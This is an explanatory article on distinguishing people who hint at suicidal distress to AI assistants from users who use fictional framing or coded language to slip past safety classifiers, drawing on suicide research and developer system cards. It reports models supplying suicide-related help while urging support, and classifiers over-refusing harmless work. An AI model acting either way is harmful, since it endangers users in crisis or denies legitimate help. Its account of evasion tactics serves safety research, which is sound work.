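# Telling indirect disclosures of distress apart from attempts to evade AI safety classifiers

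## What are indirect disclosure and adversarial evasion, and why do they look alike?

People who are thinking about suicide often let someone else know without stating it. They may joke about it or give the thought to a character in a story. Hinting at one's own distress or suicidal thoughts in this way is called indirect disclosure, or oblique disclosure. The listener used to be a relative, a friend or a doctor, but now it can also be an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The companies behind these assistants run safeguards that look for signs of crisis and keep the model from giving out dangerous information.

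Other people want to get past those safeguards, and they may also use a joke or a story to obtain content that an assistant normally refuses to produce. Adversarial evasion means wording a request so that a safeguard fails to detect what the user is asking for. The two groups need very different replies, and mistakes can be grave. Axios reported in *Study* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and other companies face lawsuits over people who died by suicide after discussing it with AI systems.

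### Suicidal thoughts, intent and disclosure

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to active planning. Clinicians grade it with instruments such as the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008), a short structured interview. The interviewer first asks whether the person has wished to be dead, or to go to sleep and not wake up, and then whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves. A yes to the second question leads to further questions. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's guide *Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*, a person at the scale's most severe level of ideation has a plan and some intent to carry it out. One level down, the person has some intent to act but no specific plan.

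In the clinical sense, intent means a person's intention to act on suicidal thoughts. AI developers use the same word for the purpose behind a request. A thriller writer asking about a death scene, for example, has a purpose but no suicidal intent.

The line between passive and active suicidal ideation has moved. *An empirical investigation of the distinction between passive and active* (2023) finds an early version in Aaron Beck's work on a 1979 rating scale, where passive ideation meant avoiding steps to save one's own life and the wish to die counted as active. Today the wish to be dead is the standard example of passive ideation. The same paper reports that studies of the common questionnaires do not find a clear line between the two. Anyone who labels messages to train a detection system faces this problem when deciding whether "I wish I wouldn't wake up" counts as a case.

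Owen, Belam and colleagues (2012), in *Suicide communication events*, define a suicide communication event as any situation in which someone lets other people know, directly or indirectly, that they feel suicidal, are thinking about suicide, or intend or plan it. *A Psychometric Pilot Study Examining the Functions of Suicidal Communications* reports that earlier research points to a variety of forms and functions, although people often assume that such communication is direct, verbal and a request for help. Disclosure, direct or indirect, concerns the speaker's own state, so a novelist who writes a suicidal character's words is not disclosing anything, even if a person in crisis might write exactly the same words.

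### Classifiers, jailbreaks and errors

A safety classifier is a model that scores messages or conversations for a category of risk and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm, described in a December 2025 post, is a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further resources could help. It triggers a crisis banner, an on-screen notice of helplines that lets the conversation continue. Other classifiers stop the reply, so a false alarm leaves the user without an answer rather than with an unneeded banner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that its cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests out of caution.

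A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model produce what it is trained or set up to refuse. Many jailbreaks work by adversarial evasion, disguising a forbidden request so that the model doesn't recognise it and therefore doesn't refuse. Jailbreaks fall within the wider field of adversarial machine learning. A taxonomy of that field from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no obvious place for a person who speaks indirectly about distress because saying it plainly is too hard.

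The two most relevant forms of speech here are fictional framing, which presents a statement or request as part of a story, role-play or character, and coded language, which uses substitute words, spellings or symbols that only some readers understand, such as "unalive" for "kill". Both have innocent uses, so a system that treats them as warning signs risks over-refusal, which means declining or hedging harmless requests. A safe completion answers the safe part of a request and withholds only the harmful part. In an example from election testing in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, a user asked for a scene in a novel built around a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model worked on the scene but left out the call script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story.

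Four numbers describe how well a classifier performs. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 messages, 20 come from people with suicidal thoughts. A classifier flags 18 of those 20 and 200 of the others.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,780 of 9,980, or 98%.
- The base rate is how common true cases are among everything the classifier scans, here 0.2%.
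- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 18 of 218, or about 8%.

All four depend on what counts as a true case. If a classifier is meant to find people in distress, a novelist's scene about a suicidal character is a false alarm. Anthropic's banner classifier flags both possible suicidal ideation and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm, so for that classifier the same scene is a correct hit.

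### One line, four senders

Suppose a user opens a conversation with "Mara has decided that tonight is her last night. She waters the plants anyway." The user doesn't mention a suicide method or ask for anything. Four kinds of user might write this.

One is a novelist who wants feedback on the rhythm of the second sentence, or a suggestion for what Mara does next. Such writers are a common source of text about suicide. *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack*, a linguistic analysis of suicidal declarations on social media, notes that suicidal people write such text, as do people with scientific, journalistic, artistic or therapeutic reasons.

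Another sender is in crisis and wants somebody to notice. Mara is more or less the sender, and the plants are the sender's own. This person hopes the reply will turn from the character to the writer.

A person who really is in crisis might also send the line to get past a safeguard. They want information that the system withholds, and they use the story to make a later question look like research for a scene.

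Testers also send such messages, though they are in no distress and want to find out what the system does. Axios reported that Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats so that the simulated users would resemble real ones. Making a test more realistic improves it, but also makes its messages harder to tell from genuine ones.

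A classifier that scores only this line must give all four people the same score, because its input is the same each time. Any threshold will therefore flag all of them or none. More training can improve the estimate of how often such a line comes from someone in distress, but it cannot help the classifier tell these four people apart.

Only information from outside the line can distinguish the four possible senders. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) similarly says that a request that looks ordinary or ambiguous on its own may mean something very different when considered with earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. If the sender wrote ten minutes earlier about losing a job and not sleeping, the sender is less likely to be the novelist. But there is no history to consider when the line is the opening message, and a tester can invent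 a history in a longer conversation.

### Two questions, four combinations

The example raises two separate questions: whether the person is in distress, and whether they are trying to get round a safeguard. Answering yes to either doesn't settle the other, so the problem can't be treated as a single choice between a cry for help and a trick.

| In distress? | Trying to get round a safeguard? | Sender of the line | What the sender wants | What a misreading can lead to |
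|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Novelist | Help with the scene | The system refuses harmless work |
| Yes | No | Person in crisis who wants to be noticed | A reply to the person behind the character | The system edits the prose and misses the writer, or treats the writer as an attacker |
| No | Yes | Tester | To learn whether the safeguard fails | The system gives out what it should withhold |
| Yes | Yes | Person in crisis who wants withheld information | An answer that the system would normally refuse | The system refuses and ends the exchange, or offers sympathy along with the information |

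The last row is the hardest because the usual responses to the two problems conflict. An assistant should be firm with a user who is trying to evade a classifier and suspicious of whatever they try next, but it should stay in the conversation with a user in distress and find out more.

The evidence is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists as a strength that the model notices when a user keeps reframing a refused request or escalates step by step. Its examples concern weapons, hacking and fake social media accounts, where persistence is a reasonable sign of bad faith. But a person in crisis who asks a third time may be getting more desperate. Persistence is then evidence of danger as well as evasion, and a system that has already classified the user as an attacker will treat it only as evidence of evasion.

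The opposite mistake is to recognise the distress but provide the material anyway. Transluce found that a model may urge a user to seek support and, in the same response, supply what the user asked for, such as suicide-related creative writing or help with practical preparations for death. These users aren't necessarily evading anything, but the finding is relevant to the last row of the table because it shows that a model can answer the first question correctly and then respond as though the request itself needed no judgement.

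### Opposite aims

Someone trying to evade a classifier needs the system to miss the purpose of their story, so the attempt fails if the assistant says plainly what it thinks the story is for. A person who discloses distress indirectly in the hope of being noticed may want the assistant to say this.

Many people in distress want to be understood but still be able to deny what they meant. Linguists have studied this kind of indirectness in settings other than suicide. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* describes a "loophole" theory, in which vague speakers can take back a meaning if someone challenges it, protecting both their reputation and the relationship. In *The alignment model of indirect communication*, Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025) give the example of someone who is thrilled by an election result but calls it "interesting", so they can back away from that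 opinion if the listener disagrees.

Owen and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to suicide. In bereaved people's accounts of 14 deaths, they found that talk of suicide threatened the standing of those involved, and that efforts to save face often made it ambiguous, humorous or euphemistic. Listeners often could not tell what the speaker meant. Because the speakers had died, the researchers inferred the motive from what others remembered. The inference is plausible, and it fits fictional framing well, because someone who writes about a character's distress can later say it was only a story.

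When asked about a request, a person disclosing distress indirectly might say it is for a story. Someone trying to evade a classifier would say the same after a refusal, and so would a novelist, truthfully. A follow-up question therefore can't tell them apart by itself, and much depends on whether the reply makes it easier for a person in distress to drop the story and talk about themselves.

Some people in crisis do not want to be understood at all. *Recognising and responding to suicidal crisis within family and social networks* (Owens, Owen and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with families and friends about suicides among young adults. It suggests that some of the seemingly normal behaviour before a death may have been a deliberate attempt to prevent intervention. A person who hides distress from an AI assistant for that reason may have no interest in forbidden content. They are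 avoiding the concern that a plain statement would bring, and this can look to a classifier like either of the other two aims.

### How developers' tests sort these cases

In its December 2025 post, Anthropic divides its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm into clearly concerning requests, benign ones, and ambiguous ones in which the user's intent is unclear. Its examples of ambiguous requests are fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. The line about Mara would be ambiguous whichever of the four senders wrote it.

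The grouping accurately describes what the model sees, but it is less useful for deciding how to respond, because the harm from misjudging an ambiguous request depends on the subject. The card for Opus 4.6 reports that the model became more careful with requests that have a legitimate use but whose phrasing suggests adversarial intent, and gives a question about nerve agents as an example. Mistakenly refusing that question inconveniences an honest asker, whereas someone honestly asking about suicide may be the person at risk.

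Anthropic doesn't have to resolve the ambiguity to show its banner. Under its published protocol, the same notice appears for users who may be expressing suicidal thoughts and for users working with fiction that centres on suicide, and its detection systems also look for people seeking advice on helping someone else. The model's reply is different because it has to address a particular person. Anthropic's September 2026 card still includes ambiguous prompts in its general safety testing, but its suicide and self-harm results only give scores for risky single messages, benign single messages and longer conversations. Without a separate score for ambiguous prompts, readers cannot tell from these results how often the model mistook a person in distress for a novelist, or the reverse.

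## How do people in crisis express it indirectly, and why?

Much of the evidence on how people hint at suicidal thoughts comes from interviews with people who knew someone who died by suicide. Owens et al. interviewed 31 relatives, partners, friends and colleagues of 14 people aged 18 to 34 who died by suicide in London, south-west England and south Wales. None of the 14 had been in contact with specialist mental health services in the year before they died, so the people close to them were probably the most likely to notice a warning.

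The informants described signals that were indirect and hard to interpret. Looking back, nearly all of them could name signs of distress, such as withdrawal, uncharacteristic rages and talk about death. They also described many "countersigns", the researchers' term for words or behaviour that suggested nothing was wrong. A person who had talked about death also went to work, joked with friends, made plans and told a parent "I'm OK". Some of this may have been concealment, but the researchers also suggest that some people wanted to spare others worry, and that some had not decided whether to live or die and were planning for both. Relatives had to choose which signals to believe, and several admitted that they had believed the reassuring ones.

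Owen and colleagues looked at what happened after such remarks. The exchange often ended in misunderstanding before it could lead to support or professional help. This finding doesn't independently confirm the other paper's, because the two almost certainly draw on the same interviews. They have most of their researchers in common and cover the same three regions and the same number of deaths.

### Metaphors, jokes and stories

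A person may say they have run out of road, or that they can't carry this any further, and never mention death. *Large Language Models in Metaphor Identification* (Simon, Bajzát and colleagues) describes a tool for finding such metaphors in posts about suicidal thoughts on a Hungarian support forum. The tool looks up a word's basic meaning, usually the more concrete one, in a dictionary and compares it with the word's meaning in the sentence. A language model then decides whether the difference makes the word a metaphor, and a human annotator checks the label.

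In a small test, between 59% and 83% of the expressions that the models labelled as metaphors really were metaphors, depending on the model. But a metaphor alone does not show that someone is in crisis, since people also say they are drowning in paperwork. Simon and colleagues want to separate metaphors of suicidal thinking from those of ordinary crisis, but their tool does not yet rate risk. They also correct spelling and remove emoticons before the analysis so that the dictionary search works, which discards part of what people type.

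The interviews contain more evidence of joking. One of Owens and colleagues' informants had several times heard a friend talk of killing himself, always with a smile and "just as you'd say hello to someone". The lack of emotion made the words unconvincing. In Germany, Hofmann and Wagner (2023) interviewed 15 women who had each lost a son, brother, partner or father to suicide, for *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*. One had heard her son say that he would kill himself if he had not achieved certain things by 25. The family shared a macabre sense of humour, and he laughed it off by asking whether she really believed him, which she didn't.

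Drinking, like joking, can give everyone a reason to forget what they heard. *Communication and interpretation of emotional distress* (Sweeney, Owens and Malone) draws on interviews with 15 young Irish men who had lost a male friend to suicide. Two described a friend who had spoken of suicidal thoughts while drinking. In one case, the group told him to shut up and put it down to "drunk talk". More generally, the men said that whatever a friend revealed over drinks was usually dropped the next day, when he went back to acting tough.

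Some young people in crisis write fictional stories about dying. In *Gender differences in suicide-related communication of young suicide victims*, Balt, Mérelle and colleagues (2021) analysed interviews with 54 parents and 19 peers of 35 people under 20 who died by suicide in the Netherlands in 2017. At least 13 of the 18 girls had expressed suicidal thoughts in diaries, online posts, drawings or such stories. The researchers don't count fiction separately, so the study doesn't show how common it is. They also treat the stories as explicit communication. A parent who finds a story after a death can see whom it was about, but someone who receives only the story cannot, and the assistant that receives the line about Mara is in that position.

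### Questions, farewells and sudden calm

The Dutch boys more often raised the subject through general talk. They asked about death or reincarnation, gave their opinions on suicide, or dropped hints such as "I am never going to be old anyway". Hofmann and Wagner report similar remarks from German men, who said they would not grow old or that their parents could not expect grandchildren from them.

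Practical questions are different because the person wants the answer. Balt and colleagues found that 18 of the 35 young people seemed to have prepared for suicide in their last months, some by looking for information online. In eight of the 18 cases, relatives discovered the preparations only after the death. Balt and colleagues also cite Frey and colleagues, who distinguish disclosure, in which someone shares suicidal thoughts to get help or to tell their own history, from communication about practical matters that shows no clear wish for help. A practical question to an AI assistant could be either kind, and the answer may also be exactly the information that a safeguard is meant to withhold.

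Farewells are easy to miss because they look like affection. Relatives of six Dutch girls came to believe the girls had been saying goodbye when they repeatedly told people they loved them, bought many presents or met friends they had not seen for a long time. Some of the German men said goodnight with unusual intensity. Others tidied up, which one family took as proof that the man was feeling better.

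Sudden calm is the most misleading of these signs. Thirteen of the 35 Dutch young people had seemed happier or more relaxed a day to several weeks before they died. Hofmann and Wagner heard the same about many of the men, and suggest that a decision to attempt suicide can bring relief after an agonising conflict. Some Dutch parents thought so too, but Balt and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive and the idea lacks a firm definition.

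Some people in crisis may also seem calm because they are numb. Owens, Derges and Abraham (2019), in *Intervening to prevent a suicide in a public place*, interviewed 12 people whom a stranger had stopped from taking their own life, and 21 people who had stopped someone else. Those at risk had typically shown no visible distress and described themselves as dissociated or "in a bubble".

### How much of it is indirect?

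Indirect disclosure was the least common pattern among the 15 men in the German study, so these examples don't show that people usually hint. Seven of the men had never talked about suicide at all, five had spoken directly of suicidal thoughts, and three had done so indirectly. Hofmann and Wagner nevertheless write in their abstract that the men communicated "mainly indirectly", which their own figures don't support.

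One man said plainly and repeatedly that he had suicidal thoughts, but his relative never took this entirely seriously. Thirteen of the 15 women had noticed some change in the man's behaviour, but only two thought at the time that it might point to suicide.

In the Dutch study, 15 of the 18 girls had told at least one person unambiguously about suicidal thoughts or plans. Only six of the 17 boys had done so in the years before they died. The boys' relatives found it hard to judge how serious the remarks were, a difficulty the girls' relatives did not mention. More of the girls had been in psychiatric care, where staff and fellow patients talk about such things, so gender may not explain the whole difference. A system trained mainly on explicit statements could still be better at recognising distress in girls than in boys.

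### The trouble with hindsight

Every informant in these studies knew that the person had died. Owens and colleagues acknowledge that people search their memories for clues they may have missed, and that a death can make an ordinary remark seem significant in hindsight. Informants may also feel pressure to explain why they didn't act, which could lead them to exaggerate how reassuring the person had seemed.

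The samples are also skewed. Owens and colleagues recruited next of kin for only 14 of 53 eligible deaths. Balt and colleagues held their interviews one and a half to two and a half years after the deaths, and parents recruited the other informants. Hofmann and Wagner spoke to one relative per man, always someone who had been closely involved in his life. This research includes very few people who had nobody close to them when they died.

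A more basic problem is that none of the three studies includes a comparison group of people who said the same things and lived. Thirteen of the 35 young people had an upswing in mood, but unhappy teenagers often have a good week, and nobody knows how many of those who did not die had one too. Interviews about deaths can give a rough idea of a sign's sensitivity but not its specificity, so they cannot show how often a joke, a question about death or a cheerful weekend means that someone is at risk.

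### What adolescents type on their phones

Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*. They collected what adolescents typed on their own phones, including messages, searches and notes, so nobody had to remember it afterwards. They could also compare young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour with psychiatric patients who had no such history.

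The team built a lexicon of words and phrases that adolescents use about suicide. They then ran it over more than six million entries from two high-risk groups and read all 8,247 entries it flagged in one of the groups. Just over half, 4,399, were about suicide. Of these, the researchers estimate that only 14.5% expressed the writer's own current, active and sincere suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Jokes and exaggeration made up 20.2%. For example, someone may write "kms", short for "kill myself", because they missed a bus or because they want to die.

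The researchers then tested which kinds of entry were more common among the 99 young people with a history than among the 41 without one. They used the odds ratio, which is 1 when the odds of a given kind of entry are the same in both groups.

| Kind of entry | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour of the writer's own | 3.27 | 1.63 to 6.55 |
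| Support for someone else who is suicidal | 3.06 | 1.15 to 8.07 |
| Suicidal thoughts of the person the writer is addressing | 2.92 | 1.41 to 5.96 |
| Jokes and exaggeration | 0.98 | 0.59 to 1.64 |

The result for jokes tempers the interview findings. Young people with a history of suicidal thoughts did not joke about suicide noticeably more than the others, so the number of such jokes someone makes appears to be a poor guide to whether they have that history. The interval is wide, however, so a moderate difference is still possible. The coders also had to decide from the text alone whether an entry was a joke, so they would have misclassified a sincere remark disguised as one. Bloom and colleagues caution that a suicidal joke may still signal vulnerability, and that nobody yet knows which kinds of language precede a crisis in the short term.

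References to other people's suicidal thoughts were more common among young people who had been suicidal themselves, whether the other person was a third party or the recipient of the message. The researchers suggest that young people who have been suicidal may be more likely to have suicidal friends. They did not test whether any of these friends were stand-ins for the writer, so the finding does not show that "my friend" often means "me". It is still a good reason not to dismiss a message just because it concerns somebody else.

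The coders read only entries that the lexicon had picked out, which is a serious limitation for studying indirect disclosure. They would never have seen a metaphor with no recognisable word for suicide or self-harm. The phones also recorded only what participants typed, not the messages they were answering.

Software had trouble with even this more explicit language. In a separate set of 171,468 hand-labelled entries, 749 (0.44%) concerned suicide. The lexicon found 86% of them, and 57% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, found the same share, but only 36% of its flags were correct. When the researchers asked it to pick out sincere, current, first-person statements from the entries the lexicon had flagged, it found 65% of them, and about two-thirds of its choices were wrong. The team had not trained the model on adolescents' messages,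 and a newer or specially trained one might do considerably better. But human coders also found it hard to judge true intent without wider context, even in plainly serious entries.

### Why people don't say it plainly

Most researchers have asked people why they said nothing about their distress, and few have asked why they hinted at it. The research on silence is still relevant, because a fear that keeps one person silent may lead another to make a joke and see how others react.

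Owen and colleagues see saving face as the main reason people hint. A hint can also test how a listener reacts before the speaker risks saying more. Good evidence for testing is hard to find, but Krychiw and Ward-Ciesielski (2019) come close in *Factors related to suicide's unpredictability*. They interviewed 15 adults, 14 of them women, who had survived at least one suicide attempt and could describe their own intentions. Many had been unsure whether they wanted anyone to intervene, and they let warning signs show or held them back depending on how they felt. Most were disappointed when nobody intervened, whether or not they had wanted people to see the attempt coming. For some, the disappointment deepened their distress and may have contributed to the attempt.

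These survivors may not have been testing anyone deliberately, but a missed hint hurt them much as a failed test would. Krychiw and Ward-Ciesielski also cite Lithuanian research in which people who disclosed suicidal thoughts before an attempt mostly met with disbelief or no response. Someone who has had that experience may well speak more cautiously the next time, or say nothing.

People may also talk about suicide because they are ambivalent about it. *A Psychometric Pilot Study Examining the Functions of Suicidal Communications* began with 35 questionnaire items on why people communicate suicidal thoughts, covering seeking help, preparing for death, relieving painful emotions and resolving ambivalence. After statistical testing on paid online volunteers, the four items that remained all concerned ambivalence. On this account, people raise the subject partly because they are still deciding,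 and the listener's reply may give them reasons to live. The pilot did not separate direct from indirect communication, but if this account is right, a vague remark may accurately reflect the person's indecision.

Some people in crisis lack the words to say so directly. Owens and colleagues suggest that young men may not have the vocabulary to talk about distress, and one mother in their study doubted her ability to explain feelings to professionals. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of people who had suicidal thoughts during pregnancy or after giving birth, some participants did not identify with the word "suicidal", so they were not being evasive if they described their state in other terms.

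Other people know what they would say but fear what would follow. One man in Owens and colleagues' study was so frightened of being sectioned (detained in hospital under British mental health law) that a friend did not call the police. Young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* feared that a professional would report them to the authorities or have them hospitalised against their will. One, who was studying away from home, held back from a university counsellor because the local reporting rules were unclear. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review of earlier research, reports that men also feared being hospitalised and worried about seeming unmanly, while young people feared losing their privacy. Most of the new mothers in the perinatal study feared that disclosure would make them look unfit to raise a child, and one told her provider that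 she was doing great because she did not want to lose her child.

Embarrassment may be more common than any of these fears. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covers two large online surveys about depression, suicidality, abuse and sexual assault. In both, more than 70% of those who had hidden at least one of the four from a clinician said they were embarrassed, and more than half said they did not want to be judged or lectured. These figures combine all four subjects, so the share for suicidal thoughts alone could differ. *Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief*, a review, describes the same shame and the fear of being thought "crazy".

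Concern for the listener can also keep people quiet. Several of Owens and colleagues' informants believed the person had hidden their distress to avoid burdening the family, especially when a relative was already unwell. One mother thought her son had decided she couldn't cope with anything more.

Some people don't think their suicidal thoughts are worth mentioning. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey about telling mental health professionals, the most common reason for not telling them was doubt about confidentiality, which 25.9% of participants gave, while 15.6% thought the suicidal thoughts would pass or were a phase. *Characterizing Silence* found a similar pattern in adolescents who had not told family or friends. Their reasons were fear of a bad reaction, resistance to intervention, dismissal of their own suicidal thoughts, and a preference for handling things alone. When someone who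 dismisses their own suicidal thoughts mentions them offhandedly, they may not be hiding anything. They may just not take the thoughts seriously, even if the thoughts are serious.

### How many people tell anyone?

The largest pooled estimate comes from *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues. Across 94 studies with more than a million participants, 45.9% of people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told someone. The average is fairly precise, but rates vary widely between studies, and the rate in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 12% to 82%. Removing outlying studies narrowed that range to between 36% and 56% and hardly changed the average.

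*A Psychometric Pilot Study Examining the Functions of Suicidal Communications* cites a meta-analysis in which 44.5% of people who died by suicide were known to have communicated their intent. *Associations of training to assist a suicidal person* reports that between a third and a half explicitly tell family members. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults* found that, according to medical records, only 13% of people aged 24 and under who died by suicide in Sweden in a single year had communicated suicidal plans. But Balt and colleagues found some form of suicide-related communication in all 35 of their cases.

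The two studies counted different things, so their results are less contradictory than they look. The Swedish researchers could count only plans that a patient had mentioned to health staff and that someone had recorded. Balt and colleagues asked parents and friends, and for the last months of life they included changes in behaviour that seemed significant only in retrospect. Earlier studies of young people who died had found rates from 5% to 85%. Balt and colleagues cite the 2016 meta-analysis by Pompili and colleagues for the view that differences in definition and quality explain much of this variation.

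None of these pooled figures gives the proportion of disclosures that are indirect, which is what designers of detection systems would most want to know. Surveys of disclosure are unlikely to capture a joke that nobody understood, because the listener didn't recognize it as a disclosure and the speaker may not count it as one. The share of people who disclose in some way is therefore probably higher than 45%, and the share who are understood is probably lower.

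### Telling a chatbot and no one else

Hallford and colleagues found that disclosure was more common in writing online than in speech, which is directly relevant to AI assistants. They give no reason in their abstract, but people writing to a stranger can't see the listener's face, which removes some of the embarrassment and worry about being a burden.

Direct evidence on chatbots is much thinner. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who hid the depth of her distress from her parents, best friend and therapist but discussed it with ChatGPT for months before she died. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people feel they would burden others with their struggles, while a chatbot is free, always available and nonjudgmental. The woman's mother believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening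 up to anyone else. She may instead have already decided to tell nobody, and confided in the chatbot because telling it didn't seem to count as telling someone, but a single case cannot show which came first.

According to NPR, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation in any given week that includes explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that would be about 1.35 million people. The estimate leaves out people who only hint, and it does not measure how many of the 1.35 million have also told a friend or a doctor.

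Wright's explanation fits the reasons people give for keeping things from clinicians. Someone who fears being lectured, hospitalized or reported to the police may talk more freely to a listener that seems unable to cause any of these. Users could stop talking so freely if they came to expect an assistant to report them. Bloom and colleagues similarly warn that young people who know software is monitoring their phone messages may disclose less or move to platforms with less oversight.

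## How well do clinicians read indirect signals, and what does asking add?

Friends and relatives often miss indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, but most have no training. Clinicians are trained, so they are an obvious standard for a safety classifier. How well they perform depends on whether they are trying to notice that someone may be suicidal now, grade how severe the thoughts are, or predict a later attempt. Many papers call all of these "suicide risk", so a system that "detects risk" may only have recognised something a person said that day.

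An AI assistant that receives the line about Mara needs to notice a possible crisis and judge how severe it is. It doesn't need to predict whether the writer will attempt suicide next year, which clinicians can't do reliably either.

### Predicting an attempt

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies that followed people over time. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved in 50 years. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* quotes the 2017 paper's results for suicide attempts. On average, a risk factor multiplied the odds of an attempt by 1.5, and no category of risk factor had an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.61. The AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later attempts suicide than to one who doesn't, so 0.5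 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Most of those studies tested one risk factor at a time. Clinicians weigh many together, but their overall judgement is not much better. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of clinicians' predictions about patients leaving hospital. Clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who later injured themselves as not at risk, and about 80% of the patients they rated as high-risk did not injure themselves.

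Expressed suicidal thoughts are a weak predictor of suicide too. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found a sensitivity of 41%, so about 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when they were assessed. Outside psychiatric care, for example in general practice, the army and prisons, sensitivity was 22%. Specificity was higher, at 86%, but suicide is so rare that only 1.7% of people who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average of nine years (the positive predictive value). Results varied widely between studies. Many assessments took place years before the death, and some people probably became suicidal only later. McHugh and colleagues still want clinicians to ask, because someone who expresses suicidal thoughts is telling them about present distress.

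*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared how well clinicians and software predicted suicide attempts among 1,818 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with psychiatric problems. The patients filled in a questionnaire on a tablet. Clinicians' assessments had an AUC of 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six months. A model that used only the patients' answers had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.77 for the same periods, and adding the clinicians' assessments barely improved it. About 40% of the patients did not complete the one-month follow-up survey, although the researchers checked medical records and adjusted for the losses.

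In the part of the sample kept back for testing, the best short model identified a high-risk group in which 31% attempted suicide within a month. That is unusually good, but around 13% of all the patients attempted suicide in that month, a far higher base rate than an AI assistant's users would have. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of base rates on a hypothetical algorithm that flags true cases ten times as often as non-cases. Its positive predictive value would be 66% for repeat self-harm among patients discharged after treatment for self-harm, and 0.1% for suicide in the general population.

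Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine-learning algorithms, most of which used health records. Positive predictive values ranged from 6% to 17%, no better than older risk questionnaires, and the researchers judge the algorithms too inaccurate for screening. These results undercut the earlier optimism of Franklin and Ribeiro, who wrote after their meta-analysis that machine learning could predict suicidal behaviour with about 90% accuracy.

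Predicting over a shorter period is harder still, because fewer people die in a day than in a year. Teismann and colleagues estimate that among patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, a typical assessment produces 77 false positives for every correct prediction over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day. These calculations assume that the assessment is equally accurate over every period, but signs that appear shortly before an attempt might be more informative than this assumption implies.

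Under England's self-harm guideline, which Teismann and colleagues quote, clinicians should not sort patients into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. There is little reason to expect a classifier to predict suicide well from chat messages. A fairer test is whether it recognises people who are suicidal when they write, and the surest way to find out whether someone is suicidal is usually to ask them.

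### Hints in the consulting room

McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, screened 319 filmed visits to British psychiatric clinics and found 83 occasions when a psychiatrist asked about suicidal thoughts. On 19 of these, the patient answered with a narrative that conveyed mixed feelings, and the psychiatrists tended to press for a yes or no.

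One patient, in tears, said she would sometimes like it all to stop. The psychiatrist later asked whether she had ever had suicidal thoughts, and she said she didn't really know. The psychiatrist then suggested that she had never done anything to harm herself. She agreed, and the conversation moved on to other symptoms. Her agreement was only about past behaviour, so the question about her thoughts was left unanswered. In another 2.5% of visits, patients volunteered that they felt suicidal and the psychiatrist asked nothing further.

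Clinicians may notice more than they record. McCabe and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists' written predictions identified 22.7% of later suicide attempts, while their frowns and the time they spent looking at the patient predicted about 90%. If that result is sound, the psychiatrists were reacting to something that their written predictions did not reflect. They may have been responding to the patient's face or voice, which a text-only system cannot observe.

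*Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which only 28.7% of people who died by suicide had disclosed suicidal intent to a health professional. British professionals judged the immediate risk to be low or absent in 85% of final appointments before a suicide. Other studies it cites report that many patients denied suicidal thoughts in the days or weeks before an attempt.

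Some of these patients were presumably hiding their thoughts. Others may have told the truth, since suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly. Teismann and colleagues cite surveys in which 11% to 17% of people said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt. In other cases, the clinician may have asked in a way that invited a denial.

### Asking in steps

Someone who says "I can't carry this any further" may be talking about a job or about being alive. An interviewer using the Columbia scale can ask directly instead of interpreting the metaphor. The interviewer first asks two questions to find out whether the person is thinking about death at all. If the person has had thoughts of killing themselves, the interviewer then asks whether they have thought about how, whether they have any intention of acting on the thoughts, and whether they have worked out a plan.

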